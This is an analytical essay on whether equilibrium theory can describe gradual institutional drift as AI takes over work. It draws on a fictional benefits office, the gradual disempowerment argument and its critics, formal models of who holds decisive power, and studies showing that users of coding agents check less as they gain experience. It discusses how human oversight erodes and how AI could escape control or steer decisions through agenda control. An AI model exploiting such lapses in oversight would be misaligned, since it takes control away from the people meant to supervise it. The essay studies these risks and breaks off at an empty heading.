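# Can equilibrium analysis represent gradual institutional drift under AI?

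## Institutional drift and the two meanings of equilibrium

Institutional drift is slow change in what an institution does while its formal rules stay the same and nobody decides on the change. Political scientists developed the idea by studying minimum wages, labour law and welfare programmes, where a statute can stay unamended for decades while its effects change greatly. Offices and companies that hand work to AI systems may drift similarly. Scholars dispute whether the usual theory of institutions can describe such change, because much of that theory rests on equilibrium, which suits things that don't change.

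An imaginary city office handles applications for housing benefit. Its written rules require a caseworker to examine and decide each application. In the first year, the office buys an AI system that drafts the letters, and caseworkers read every file and rewrite many of the drafts. The drafts improve. By the third year, the system attaches a recommendation to each file. Most caseworkers have seen few bad recommendations, so they read the recommendation before the file and sometimes instead of it. By the fifth year, the system approves or refuses each claim, sends the letter and starts any payment, and a caseworker confirms the day's decisions in one batch each evening. No manager told anyone to stop examining applications. The wording of the rule has not changed, and a caseworker's name is still on every decision.

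### What drifts

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) defines an institution as a system of rules, norms, beliefs and organisations that produces regular behaviour and that each person under its influence must take as given. The housing office has all of these: the written rule, the organisation, the caseworkers' beliefs about what their colleagues and supervisors do, and an oversight norm, which is a shared expectation that people will check a certain kind of work or decision.

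One of these parts can exist without the others. Greif (2000), in *Historical (and Comparative) Institutional Analysis*, calls a rule that nobody follows "a dead word with no influence on behavior". Norms, in turn, often have no text. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, gives the example of senatorial courtesy, which in effect gives a US senator a veto over judicial appointments in the senator's own state, though no formal Senate rule provides for it. An unwritten oversight norm can likewise disappear without any change to a document, and an auditor who reads only the documents will find nothing wrong.

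Definitions of drift differ in how much intention they require. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) define drift as occurring when people deliberately hold rules in place while a shifting context alters the rules' effects. Their simple example is the US federal minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. They distinguish drift from conversion, in which political actors turn an existing institution to a new purpose. For example, American corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions.

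*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) quotes in full an earlier definition by Hacker and Pierson that is stricter still. It requires that a policy's effects change substantially because its surroundings have shifted. It also requires that policy makers fail to update the policy "despite the recognition of alternatives" because of pressure from intense minority interests or from actors who exploit veto points. By that standard the housing office has not drifted, at least in its first five years, since nobody there saw an alternative and blocked it.

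Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use a less demanding definition of drift, which doesn't require anyone to actively block an update. Policy makers may lack the votes for one, or may put other matters first. Galvin and Hacker still reserve the word for cases in which the formal rules stay fixed while the outside world changes, but they concede that drift often overlaps with conversion, where the people inside an institution change their own behaviour. The housing office belongs in that overlap because its practice changed as AI systems outside it improved, though nobody set out to give the office a new purpose.

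The definition of drift matters for the argument about equilibrium. Drift in Hacker and Pierson's strict sense involves winners who see what is happening and have reasons to prevent a correction, and game theory handles such strategic behavior well. Drift in the wide sense, where nobody need be blocking anything, is harder for it to represent. A case that at first fits only the wide definition can later fit the strict one also, for example if a manager with a savings target notices in year six what has happened and quietly resists a review.

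### Equilibrium as a matter of strategy

Suppose two caseworkers, Ana and Ben, each choose for the coming year whether to check the AI system's work or skip the check. The payoffs below are invented, and Ana's comes first in each cell.

| | Ben checks | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana skips** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both check, they share the load and catch most errors. If only one checks, she falls behind on her caseload, while her colleague goes home early and still benefits from the errors she catches. If both skip, both go home early and complaints pile up.

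A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the table, both caseworkers checking is an equilibrium, because either would drop from 3 to 2 by skipping. Both skipping is also an equilibrium, because either would drop from 1 to 0 by checking. Both caseworkers prefer the first equilibrium, but the definition alone gives no reason to expect it over the second. Theories of equilibrium selection are meant to explain which equilibrium a group reaches when several are possible.

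Now suppose Ana chooses first while Ben watches, and Ben announces that he will skip whatever she does. If Ana believes him, she skips too, and neither can gain by changing plans, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But Ben's threat isn't credible, because if Ana checked, he would get 3 by checking and only 2 by skipping. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. This rules out Ben's threat and leaves the equilibrium in which Ana checks and Ben copies her choice. The refinement matters for oversight because much oversight relies on threats, such as the threat of an audit, that the supervisor might not carry out. Callander and Krehbiel apply the same requirement to their two-period model of a legislature and an agency, which they solve backwards from the last move.

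When colleagues meet year after year, their strategies can depend on everything that has happened before. Shepsle describes how such history-contingent strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because how I treat you today affects how you treat me tomorrow. If the players met only once, each would do better to defect. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the present state of affairs, such as the backlog or the skill of the staff, and not on how it came about. It suits the analysis of slow change because the state can move while everyone's strategy remains the same.

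From here on, "strategic equilibrium" means Nash equilibrium and its refinements. Some theorists hold that institutions are themselves equilibria of this kind. The economic historian Douglass North had described institutions as the rules of the game, which players find already in place. For the economist Andrew Schotter and the political scientist Randall Calvert, players create the rules by continuing to play in a certain way. In a passage that Shepsle quotes, Calvert denied that an institution is a "separate animal". People act rationally given what they expect of one another, he argued, and "institution" is a name for those expectations and strategies once they are clear, shared and lasting. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, illustrate the idea with traffic. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so. The law helps them coordinate, but the expectation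 motivates them. A law that required women to drive on the right and men on the left would fail, however clearly it was written.

This view fits the housing office rather well. The rule that a caseworker must examine each application has force as long as Ana and Ben expect each other to check. Once they expect each other to skip the check, the equilibrium is different, even though the rule in the handbook hasn't changed. The view can also account for deliberate change. Shepsle recalls childhood baseball games in which the boy who owned the bat and ball could insist on his own rule for balls that rolled into the creek, and the others went along. But that boy knew he wanted a new rule, whereas the housing office has no one who knowingly wants one.

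### Equilibrium as a state of rest

Physicists, ecologists and many economists use "equilibrium" differently, to mean a point where a changing system stays once it gets there, whether or not anyone in it is choosing strategically. "Steady state" is a clearer name for this. Adding one more quantity to the example is enough to show a steady state.

Let *s*, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how good Ana and Ben are at spotting the system's mistakes. Each year they lose a tenth of this skill, and practice restores some of it:

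*s* (next year) = 0.9 × *s* (this year) + 0.1 × *c*

Here *c* is the share of the two who check during the year (1, ½ or 0). Two unskilled checkers catch little, so let the payoff to each from checking together be 3*s*, where *s* is skill, instead of the table's 3. Checking when the other checks is then worthwhile only if 3*s* is at least 2, which means skill of at least two-thirds. Suppose both check whenever skill is at least that high and both skip otherwise.

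An office that starts with skill at 0.7 rises to 0.73 after one year and about 0.76 after two, and keeps climbing towards 1. An office that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.54 after one year, about 0.49 after two and about 0.21 after ten, and keeps falling towards 0. The two steady states are 1 and 0. Each has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. The upper state's basin is every skill level from two-thirds up, and the lower state's is every level below that. Skill is a slow variable because it changes little in one round of decisions but a great deal over many.

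The process is also path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on where it started or on the order of early events. For example, a wave of retirements might lower skill by 0.1 in the office that starts at 0.7. If the retirements come immediately, skill drops to 0.6 and then keeps falling to the bottom. If they come ten years later, when skill has climbed to about 0.9, the office recovers, even though the loss and the rules are the same.

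In the office that starts at 0.6, both caseworkers skip checking every year. Neither could gain by checking alone, because that would lower the checker's payoff by 1 that year. A lone checker slows the decline but can never lift skill back over two-thirds, so the strategy is a Markov perfect equilibrium even for caseworkers who care about the distant future. (If they were patient enough, there would also be an equilibrium in which they agree to keep checking at 0.6 for the sake of later years.) When both skip, the office is therefore in strategic equilibrium throughout its decline, even though it is far from a steady state for more than a decade.

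Conversely, people who act purely from habit, without comparing payoffs, may settle into a steady state that is not a strategic equilibrium. A strategic equilibrium means that nobody would want to act differently given what the others do, whereas a steady state means that nothing is still changing.

### Why change seems to need an outside cause

In 1996 the political scientists Hall and Taylor compared schools of institutional theory and raised an objection that Greif and Laitin quote and set out to answer. Hall and Taylor granted that the game-theoretic approach explains well why existing institutions persist. But if institutions are equilibria, the arrangement before a reform was probably a Nash equilibrium too, and nobody in a Nash equilibrium has a reason to depart from it. The approach therefore has trouble explaining why the reform happened, and Hall and Taylor wrote that it "embroils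 such analysts in a contradiction". Greif and Laitin infer that if everyone's behaviour is already a best response, change must originate outside the institution, and change from within seems self-contradictory.

How far the objection applies to the housing office depends on the office's current state. Hall and Taylor are right when skill is at 1 and both caseworkers check, because the office is then in both a strategic equilibrium and a steady state. Nothing in the table or the equation will move it from there, and only a shock like the retirements can.

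Away from a steady state, we cannot infer that nothing changes from the fact that nobody wants to act differently. Suppose the AI system errs so rarely that even a caseworker who checks every file gets little practice at finding mistakes, and the 0.1 in front of *c* falls to 0.06. Skill now falls from 1 towards 0.6 even though both caseworkers check everything. For seventeen years, neither changes their conduct. After eighteen, skill is 0.66, just below the two-thirds at which checking is worthwhile, and both stop. No outside event triggered the collapse, and both caseworkers followed a best response throughout. Skill here is what Greif and Laitin call a quasi-parameter, a condition that actors treat as fixed but that their institution slowly changes.

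We should not read too much into this, because the equation assumes the erosion. Whether skill really decays this way under good AI systems is an empirical question. A defender of Hall and Taylor could add that the purchase of the AI system was itself an outside event. That is fair, but the purchase came eighteen years before the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a theory that stops at the purchase leaves out most of the explanation.

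In *Explaining Institutional Change*, Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021) attribute the problem more to modelling habits than to game theory itself. Theorists of this school usually want to explain a type of institution, such as money or a traffic convention. To keep their models general, they give all agents the same beliefs and resources, ignore surrounding institutions and assume that people follow the rules. Change then appears as a jump from one equilibrium to the next, with long periods of stability in between. Aydinonat and Ylikoski argue that this picture comes from the method, not the historical record. They think game theory can do better if theorists drop some of these simplifications, though the resulting models would be less general.

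The calculations for the housing office have several of the same faults. They treat Ana and Ben as interchangeable and give "check" one clear meaning. In a real office, a caseworker who scrolls through a summary on her screen may sincerely believe she has examined the application. Her idea of what counts as examining can narrow year by year while she believes throughout that she is complying, and a table with two options per player cannot represent that change.

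### Three complaints

When critics say that equilibrium analysis cannot represent drift, they may mean that drift involves no choice, that it never settles, or that it changes the game itself. People often treat these as one objection, though they are distinct.

Shepsle credits the political scientist Edward Sait with an early version of the idea that nobody chooses how institutions change. In 1938, Sait described law, feudalism and language as structures that form and re-form through forces nobody really understands. In Shepsle's paraphrase, Sait sees an institution as an accretion that changes "ever so slowly and never by identifiable human agency". Shepsle clearly doesn't share this view, and compares Sait to someone seeing a coral reef for the first time.

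Saying that nobody chose the drift can mean that nobody chose the result or that nobody chose anything. The first claim is true of the housing office and is compatible with strategic equilibrium, since many equilibria in game theory are results that nobody wanted. At a skill of 0.6, the caseworkers would get 1.8 each if both checked, but they get 1 each because neither will check alone. The second claim is a far more serious objection. If a caseworker confirms the evening batch as unthinkingly as she locks the door, the payoff table does not describe her behavior, even if the equation for skill still tracks what happens to the office. One could tell the two cases apart by observing whether checking responds to workload, to audits and to what colleagues do.

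The objection that drift never settles applies to steady states but not to strategic equilibrium, because a Markov perfect path can keep moving forever. How much the objection matters depends partly on speed. When both caseworkers skip, their skill halves in six or seven years. If the office replaces its software every few months, and each version changes the payoffs, the steady state poorly predicts where the office will be at any given date, though it may still give the direction. Evidence from politics on whether drift ends is mixed. Galvin and Hacker followed drift in four areas of American policy and found that it ended in major legislation in health care and welfare but not in labour law or disability insurance. They expect the pressure for an update to grow as a policy moves further from its purpose, so on their account some drift ends or is at least interrupted. Complexity economists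 hold that some systems never stop adjusting.

The remaining complaint, that drift changes the game, applies to both meanings of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium presupposes a set of players, the actions available to each, and their payoffs. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift gives new players strong incentives to appear. Groups form around the problems that a drifting policy creates, and they tend to conflict with the policy's original backers. Since the old policy stays in force, both sides have to build workarounds, which create further problems.

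New actors could appear around the housing office, such as advisers who specialise in appeals against automated refusals, a software firm that comes to know the caseload better than the managers do, and applicants whose own AI systems write their applications. A modeller can include a fair amount of this. Skill already changes Ana and Ben's payoffs from year to year, and the software firm could be a third player who may or may not enter. But the modeller has to specify the possible entrants and their options in advance. Changing preferences are a further difficulty. A caseworker who joins in year six and has never seen anyone examine a file may not think of checking as part of the job. If so, the payoff of 3 in the corner of the table, which represented what two conscientious colleagues got out of doing the work properly, no longer measures anything she cares about.

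## Gradual disempowerment: the argument that people lose influence without a takeover

The housing office drifts while the city council, the courts and the local press stay much as they were, so somebody outside it could still notice and correct the drift. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) consider the case where the economy, the state and the culture all drift together. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over all three even if no AI system rebels or seeks power, and they call this process gradual disempowerment.

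### When institutions stop needing people

The argument begins with why large institutions serve people tolerably well today. People have some explicit control, since they vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the less visible fact that economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human participation. A firm that treats its staff badly enough loses them and then loses money. If AI can do the staff's work, the firm no longer has that reason to treat them well.

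In the economy, AI systems become cheaper or better than people at one job after another, including decision-making jobs, so employers replace workers with them. People who no longer earn wages also have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.

Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers and as officials. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The usual comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their populations. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens believe and do. Politicians may keep signing laws that AI systems have proposed, drafted and interpreted, much as the caseworkers confirm the evening batch.

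The argument about culture is less familiar. Machines come to supply more of the songs, news and political arguments, and more of some people's companionship. In the past, an ideology that left its followers unable to feed themselves tended to die out with them. Once machines do the work, such an ideology can survive, and so can the belief that people should hand over power to AI as fast as possible.

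People might use their influence in one domain to protect themselves in another, for example by passing laws that reserve jobs for humans. But companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to lobby against such laws and to win over public opinion. If they succeed, they become richer and can lobby harder. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible. They think it could even end in human extinction, because other uses would compete for the large amounts of land, energy and food that people need. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and they think alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, would not be enough.

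The argument is made in words, without a formal model, and it depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share, stated or not.

### Incentives, selection and feedback

The argument combines several mechanisms, and equilibrium analysis copes with some of them much better than with others.

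The claim about taxes concerns incentives. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which its citizens produce 90 and AI systems 10. If the government neglects its citizens, it loses a third of what they produce, or 30 units, to strikes and emigration. Keeping them content costs 20 units, so the government does it. Now suppose the citizens' share of production falls while total output stays at 100. Once they produce less than 60 units, the government loses less than 20 by neglecting them, and a government that cares only about output stops serving them, even though its motives haven't changed. This is ordinary strategic analysis with one slowly changing variable, the citizens' share of output.

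Kulveit and colleagues also write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is selection, and it would work even if nobody responded to incentives. For example, half of an industry's output might come from firms that have people approve every important decision and grow by 3% a year, and the other half from firms that have automated their approvals and grow by 8%. If no firm ever changes its policy, the firms with human approval will produce 28% of the industry's output after twenty years and less than 9% after fifty. A Nash equilibrium explains why a player sticks to a strategy, but the shift in output here is explained only by the difference in growth rates.

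However, selection only works on institutions that have rivals. The housing office has none, since applicants cannot take their claim to a better-run city without moving there. National governments compete, but one state rarely replaces another. The selection argument is therefore strongest for firms and rather weak for many of the public institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, unless competitive pressure reaches them indirectly through lobbying or military rivalry.

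Lobbying is an example of feedback between domains, but feedback alone doesn't determine whether people keep or lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the economy, culture and state, which start out good, wouldn't reinforce one another in staying good. People with money can fund campaigns and buy the culture they like, and people with votes can protect their money. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback can easily work in the opposite direction. Both are right about the feedback. A system of this kind can have two steady states, one in which people keep influence in every domain and one in which they have it in none, each with its own basin of attraction. To show that we are heading for the bad one, Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that AI moves the boundary between the basins past our current position. They give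 reasons to think it might, but they don't estimate where the boundary lies.

### Earlier accounts without a single culprit

Much theoretical work on AI risk concerns whether a few very powerful agents, each maximising a fixed goal, would fight, trade or make binding agreements. Strategic equilibrium suits that question well because there are few players and the analyst can write down what each one wants.

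Gradual disempowerment belongs to a different line of work. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that some dangers are neither accidents nor deliberate misuse, the two categories analysts used at the time. For example, AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence without any system failing or anyone meaning harm. They called such risks structural because they arise from the situation AI creates for people, not from one person's act or one machine's fault.

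In the same year, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which institutions use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit. These measures slowly diverge from what people care about, and people lose the ability to steer. Christiano also described a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence escape human control. Kulveit and colleagues develop something closer to the first scenario.

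Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine being the cause. Critch defined a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", and gave wars and economies as examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, said that roles, such as producer and consumer, and market structure, such as the presence of monopolies or unions, explain more than the choices of particular firms.

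Replacing one of two bargaining superintelligences with another that has different goals changes the bargain, whereas replacing one firm in Critch's stories leaves the outcome the same because another firm takes over its role. Critch's stories can still be consistent with equilibrium thinking, since the textbook theory of competitive markets is an equilibrium theory and also ignores who the individual firms are. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add to Critch the claim about dependence, which explains why competition has been fairly good for people until now.

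### Which good states would last?

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, use the language of equilibrium themselves. In July 2025 they held a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" alongside a large machine-learning conference. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do roughly everything people can do. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any" and whether future civilisations might have several basins of attraction. The word "equilibria" was absent from the title of a second workshop in December 2025 but returned in the title of the third, in May 2026. Questions in the 2026 announcement included what good stable states we might hope to reach and whether any equilibrium preserves human values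 that are not competitive.

In these questions "equilibrium" nearly always means a steady state, and the organisers also want to know whether a civilisation would return to it after a shock. But some of the speakers reasoned strategically. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), a set of notes taken by an audience member, reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Good values may be a disadvantage, since someone who refuses to do certain things has fewer options than someone who will do anything. Or competition may leave everybody worse off, as in an arms race. The classic solution is for the parties to foresee the damage and make credible commitments to avoid it, but Carlsmith thought it unclear how often they would manage to.

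Carlsmith also discussed a more hopeful idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their ruthless rivals do to gain resources and then spend those resources differently. If this is true, selection does little harm to good values. Carlsmith thought there were many reasons the assumption might fail.

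In another talk at the workshop, the speaker applied selection to whole states, arguing that a state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition can favour institutions that make people worse off. Schaeffer could not tell whether this was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". In the next talk, Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with evolutionary game theory. He argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which welfare survives. So whether welfare survives may depend on the number of competing states. After the workshop, Duvenaud concluded that still nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests continue to count.

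### What economists hold fixed

Kulveit wrote in February 2026 that an economic model reduces a complicated world to something like ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Choices that work for a human economy may fail after AGI, because AI may change the things that the models hold fixed.

Economists usually take people's preferences, for example, as given. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults. The child has preferences, but the parents can change most of them, often just by pointing out consequences or offering something new. If AI systems can do that to us, then a model that predicts what firms will produce from what consumers want omits the most important change, which is the change in what consumers want.

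He makes a similar point about property. Most models assume that owners keep what they own. But ownership is often just a database record of a claim that a state is willing to enforce, so a forecast that people will live comfortably on their shares is partly a forecast about politics. Markets also depend on being able to count the participants. An AI system can run as a thousand copies, split into variants or merge with another system, and nobody has settled whether those copies count as one participant or many.

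The theory of comparative advantage implies that people will still find work even if AI is better at everything, because an AI system that does one job cannot do another at the same time. But the theory can hold even if wages fall below what people need to live on. If one more AI copy, as productive as a human worker, costs ten cents an hour to run, an employer will not pay a person more than that for the same work.

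Kulveit calculates that if a model relies on the conventional view on ten questions, any of which could overturn its result, and that view has a 60% chance of being right on each, it will be right on all ten only 0.6% of the time. The calculation assumes the ten are independent, which they surely aren't, so the figure is best read as a warning about long chains of assumptions. The same warning applies to the gradual disempowerment argument, which also has many steps.

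This is a weaker complaint than it may seem. Kulveit doesn't reject models. He accepts narrow ones whose authors mark the assumptions clearly, and he points to economists who have already modelled how parents form their children's preferences. A theorist could answer much of his critique by turning a fixed quantity, such as preferences or the security of property, into a slow variable. The number of players is harder, since a Nash equilibrium presupposes it. (Complexity economists, whom a later section discusses, object to equilibrium more fundamentally.)

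### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of the American research organisation RAND make almost no assumptions about preferences. They track who has the power to settle a decision and how that changes. Their work builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of turning conflicting preferences into one group decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the same theory to public control of AI development.

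The central concept is a decisive coalition. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive between two options if the group chooses one over the other whenever every member of the coalition prefers it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to the minimal ones.

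Suppose a panel of five people hears appeals against the housing office and decides by majority. Any three members who agree can decide an appeal, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. Each time a member retires, the city gives the vacant seat to a different AI system.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions with people only | Mixed | With AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
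| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so the change appears in their composition rather than their size. The first AI seat removes six of the ten minimal coalitions in which people can decide by themselves, although people still hold four of the five seats and most observers would call the change minor. With the third AI seat, people can no longer decide anything unless at least one AI system agrees. The pattern is the same when larger coalitions are included. There are always sixteen decisive coalitions, and the number made up only of people falls from sixteen to five, then to one, then to none.

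Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose influence. Two of them are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide. Both occur on the panel, because an AI system replaces each person who retires. If the city left the seats empty instead, only disenfranchisement would occur, and the size metric would reflect it, since a minimal coalition has two members when three people are left and one member when one person is left.

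The remaining pathway, agenda control, needs no AI votes. Suppose all five members are human again and there are three possible remedies, A, B and C. Two members prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and one prefers C to A and A to B. By majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If software chooses which two remedies reach the panel, it can produce any result by pairing A with B to get A, B with C to get B, or C with A to get C. The members would still vote freely, and the table would still show ten coalitions made up only of people.

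*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) describes a general form of this kind of power. A selection function determines which permissible actions a decision-maker sees. An AI system that controls the function can leave options out, rank the rest, and frame the reasons for each. Requiring human approval at the end limits what the system can do by itself, but it doesn't restore options that nobody saw. An audit of the appeals panel would therefore have to record what the software left out as well as who voted.

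In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The panel can reach this state sooner than the table suggests if the city installs copies of one AI system that always vote alike, because we can then count the copies as one voter. With two such seats, the AI system needs only one human vote to win, and the people can outvote it only if they all agree. With three, it wins every vote alone, even though two people remain on the panel.

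Taken literally, though, the terminal state doesn't match the loss of human influence very well. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its members, but jurors still have influence. A panel of five AI systems that vote independently has ten minimal coalitions, so it is not in the terminal state, even though no person has any say. The composition metric distinguishes these cases, and it seems the most useful of the three.

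The model has no payoffs, so one cannot use it to explain why the city filled the seats with AI systems or to predict whether it will do so again. The table looks the same whether the council wanted to save money, copied a neighbouring city or never discussed the matter. This is partly an advantage for studying drift, because one can measure a change that nobody decided on without inventing motives for it. But it limits the advice one can draw from the model. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. Whether a minimum of three people would protect the panel depends on whether the three would read the files, which in turn depends on their incentives and habits.

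The case for irreversibility also rests on claims that the formal coalition model doesn't establish. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives several plausible reasons why people might not recover control: the AI systems would have to hand it back, people might have lost the skill to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" based on this approach. Such measures would help with the housing office, where a formal count would show a human name on every decision. But an override rate near zero could mean either that the caseworkers have stopped checking or that the system is nearly always right.

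### Does it reduce to other risks?

The last coalition left might also be a single person. Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, and that researchers already study both dangers. He doubts that well-behaved AI would leave everybody powerless, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

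He considers the economy, culture and the state in turn. When wages disappear, he argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Their AI advisers can invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People with money will then decide which culture sells. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. They meet repeatedly, so they can sustain cooperation, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and truthful AI advisers would warn them in time. A slow process also leaves time to respond, unlike a sudden takeover.

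Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with aligned AI. People need not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has the real say he had centuries ago in what its predecessors collected and how it was spent. Another participant objected that British kings didn't lose power through quiet drift, and said that one was executed, another was deposed, and their successors gave way with those examples in mind. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether a title can outlast the power that went with it.

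Kulveit's more important reply disputes who the players are. Davidson's argument about cooperation assumes that the dozens of people at the top are in charge, but Kulveit thinks the nominal head of a state or a large company is often closer to its servant. He argues that an AI system working for the US government will be loyal either to the institution, in which case officials end up approving what it proposes, or to the president personally. Loyalty to the president would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some would see it and accept it, trading control in the distant future for a century of wealth and power.

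Davidson's argument about total disempowerment is stronger than the paper's. The paper gives no detailed story in which every powerful person loses influence while AI systems follow instructions, and he is right to ask for one. But he also grants that competition and cultural change could strip most people of influence without anyone grabbing power. He regards this as a different mechanism from a coup, but it would still be gradual disempowerment for most people.

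Observation could test part of the remaining disagreement. For example, a minister might order a department's AI systems to do something the department's procedures discourage, such as reopening ten thousand refused claims. If the order takes effect as quickly as it would have with human staff, the people at the top are still players in the sense Davidson needs. If such orders regularly lead instead to a consultation, a risk assessment and a recommendation to change nothing, Kulveit's description is closer to the truth.

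## Checking the work of AI agents: how oversight declines when little goes wrong

In the housing office, an override rate near zero is hard to interpret because nobody records what the caseworkers look at. Programmers leave better records of how they check AI. Many now work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and act on the programmer's computer, for example by running commands or reading files. An agent can ask permission before each action, and its developer can count how often people approve, turn off the requests or stop the agent mid-task.

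### What experienced users stop checking

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) is the largest such count. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and some with software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

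Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic also notes that automatic approval was off by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to match a preference they already had. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

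The figures on experience also call for caution because they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to let the agent run from the start. Interruption rates per turn can also mislead. Suppose a beginner's turn contains 10 actions and an expert's contains 20. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the expert 9%, the beginner interrupts once per 200 actions and the expert once per 222. The expert then interrupts slightly less often per action, despite the higher rate per turn.

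Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log. Users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they objected to what the agent had produced, often by correcting it or reporting a failure.

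Permission requests get much less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most requests are harmless, so 97% might be about right. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic filter, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is very low, given that the testers knew they were being evaluated.

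In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one type of action without a close look (61% compared with 67%). Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards.

Oversight has therefore changed form for errors that stop a program from working, but it has declined for security errors. People still check whether the agent builds what they asked for, because a program that doesn't work is hard to miss. Few people look for a command that copies a password file to a stranger's server, which has no visible effect on the program.

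### A checker who learns only by checking

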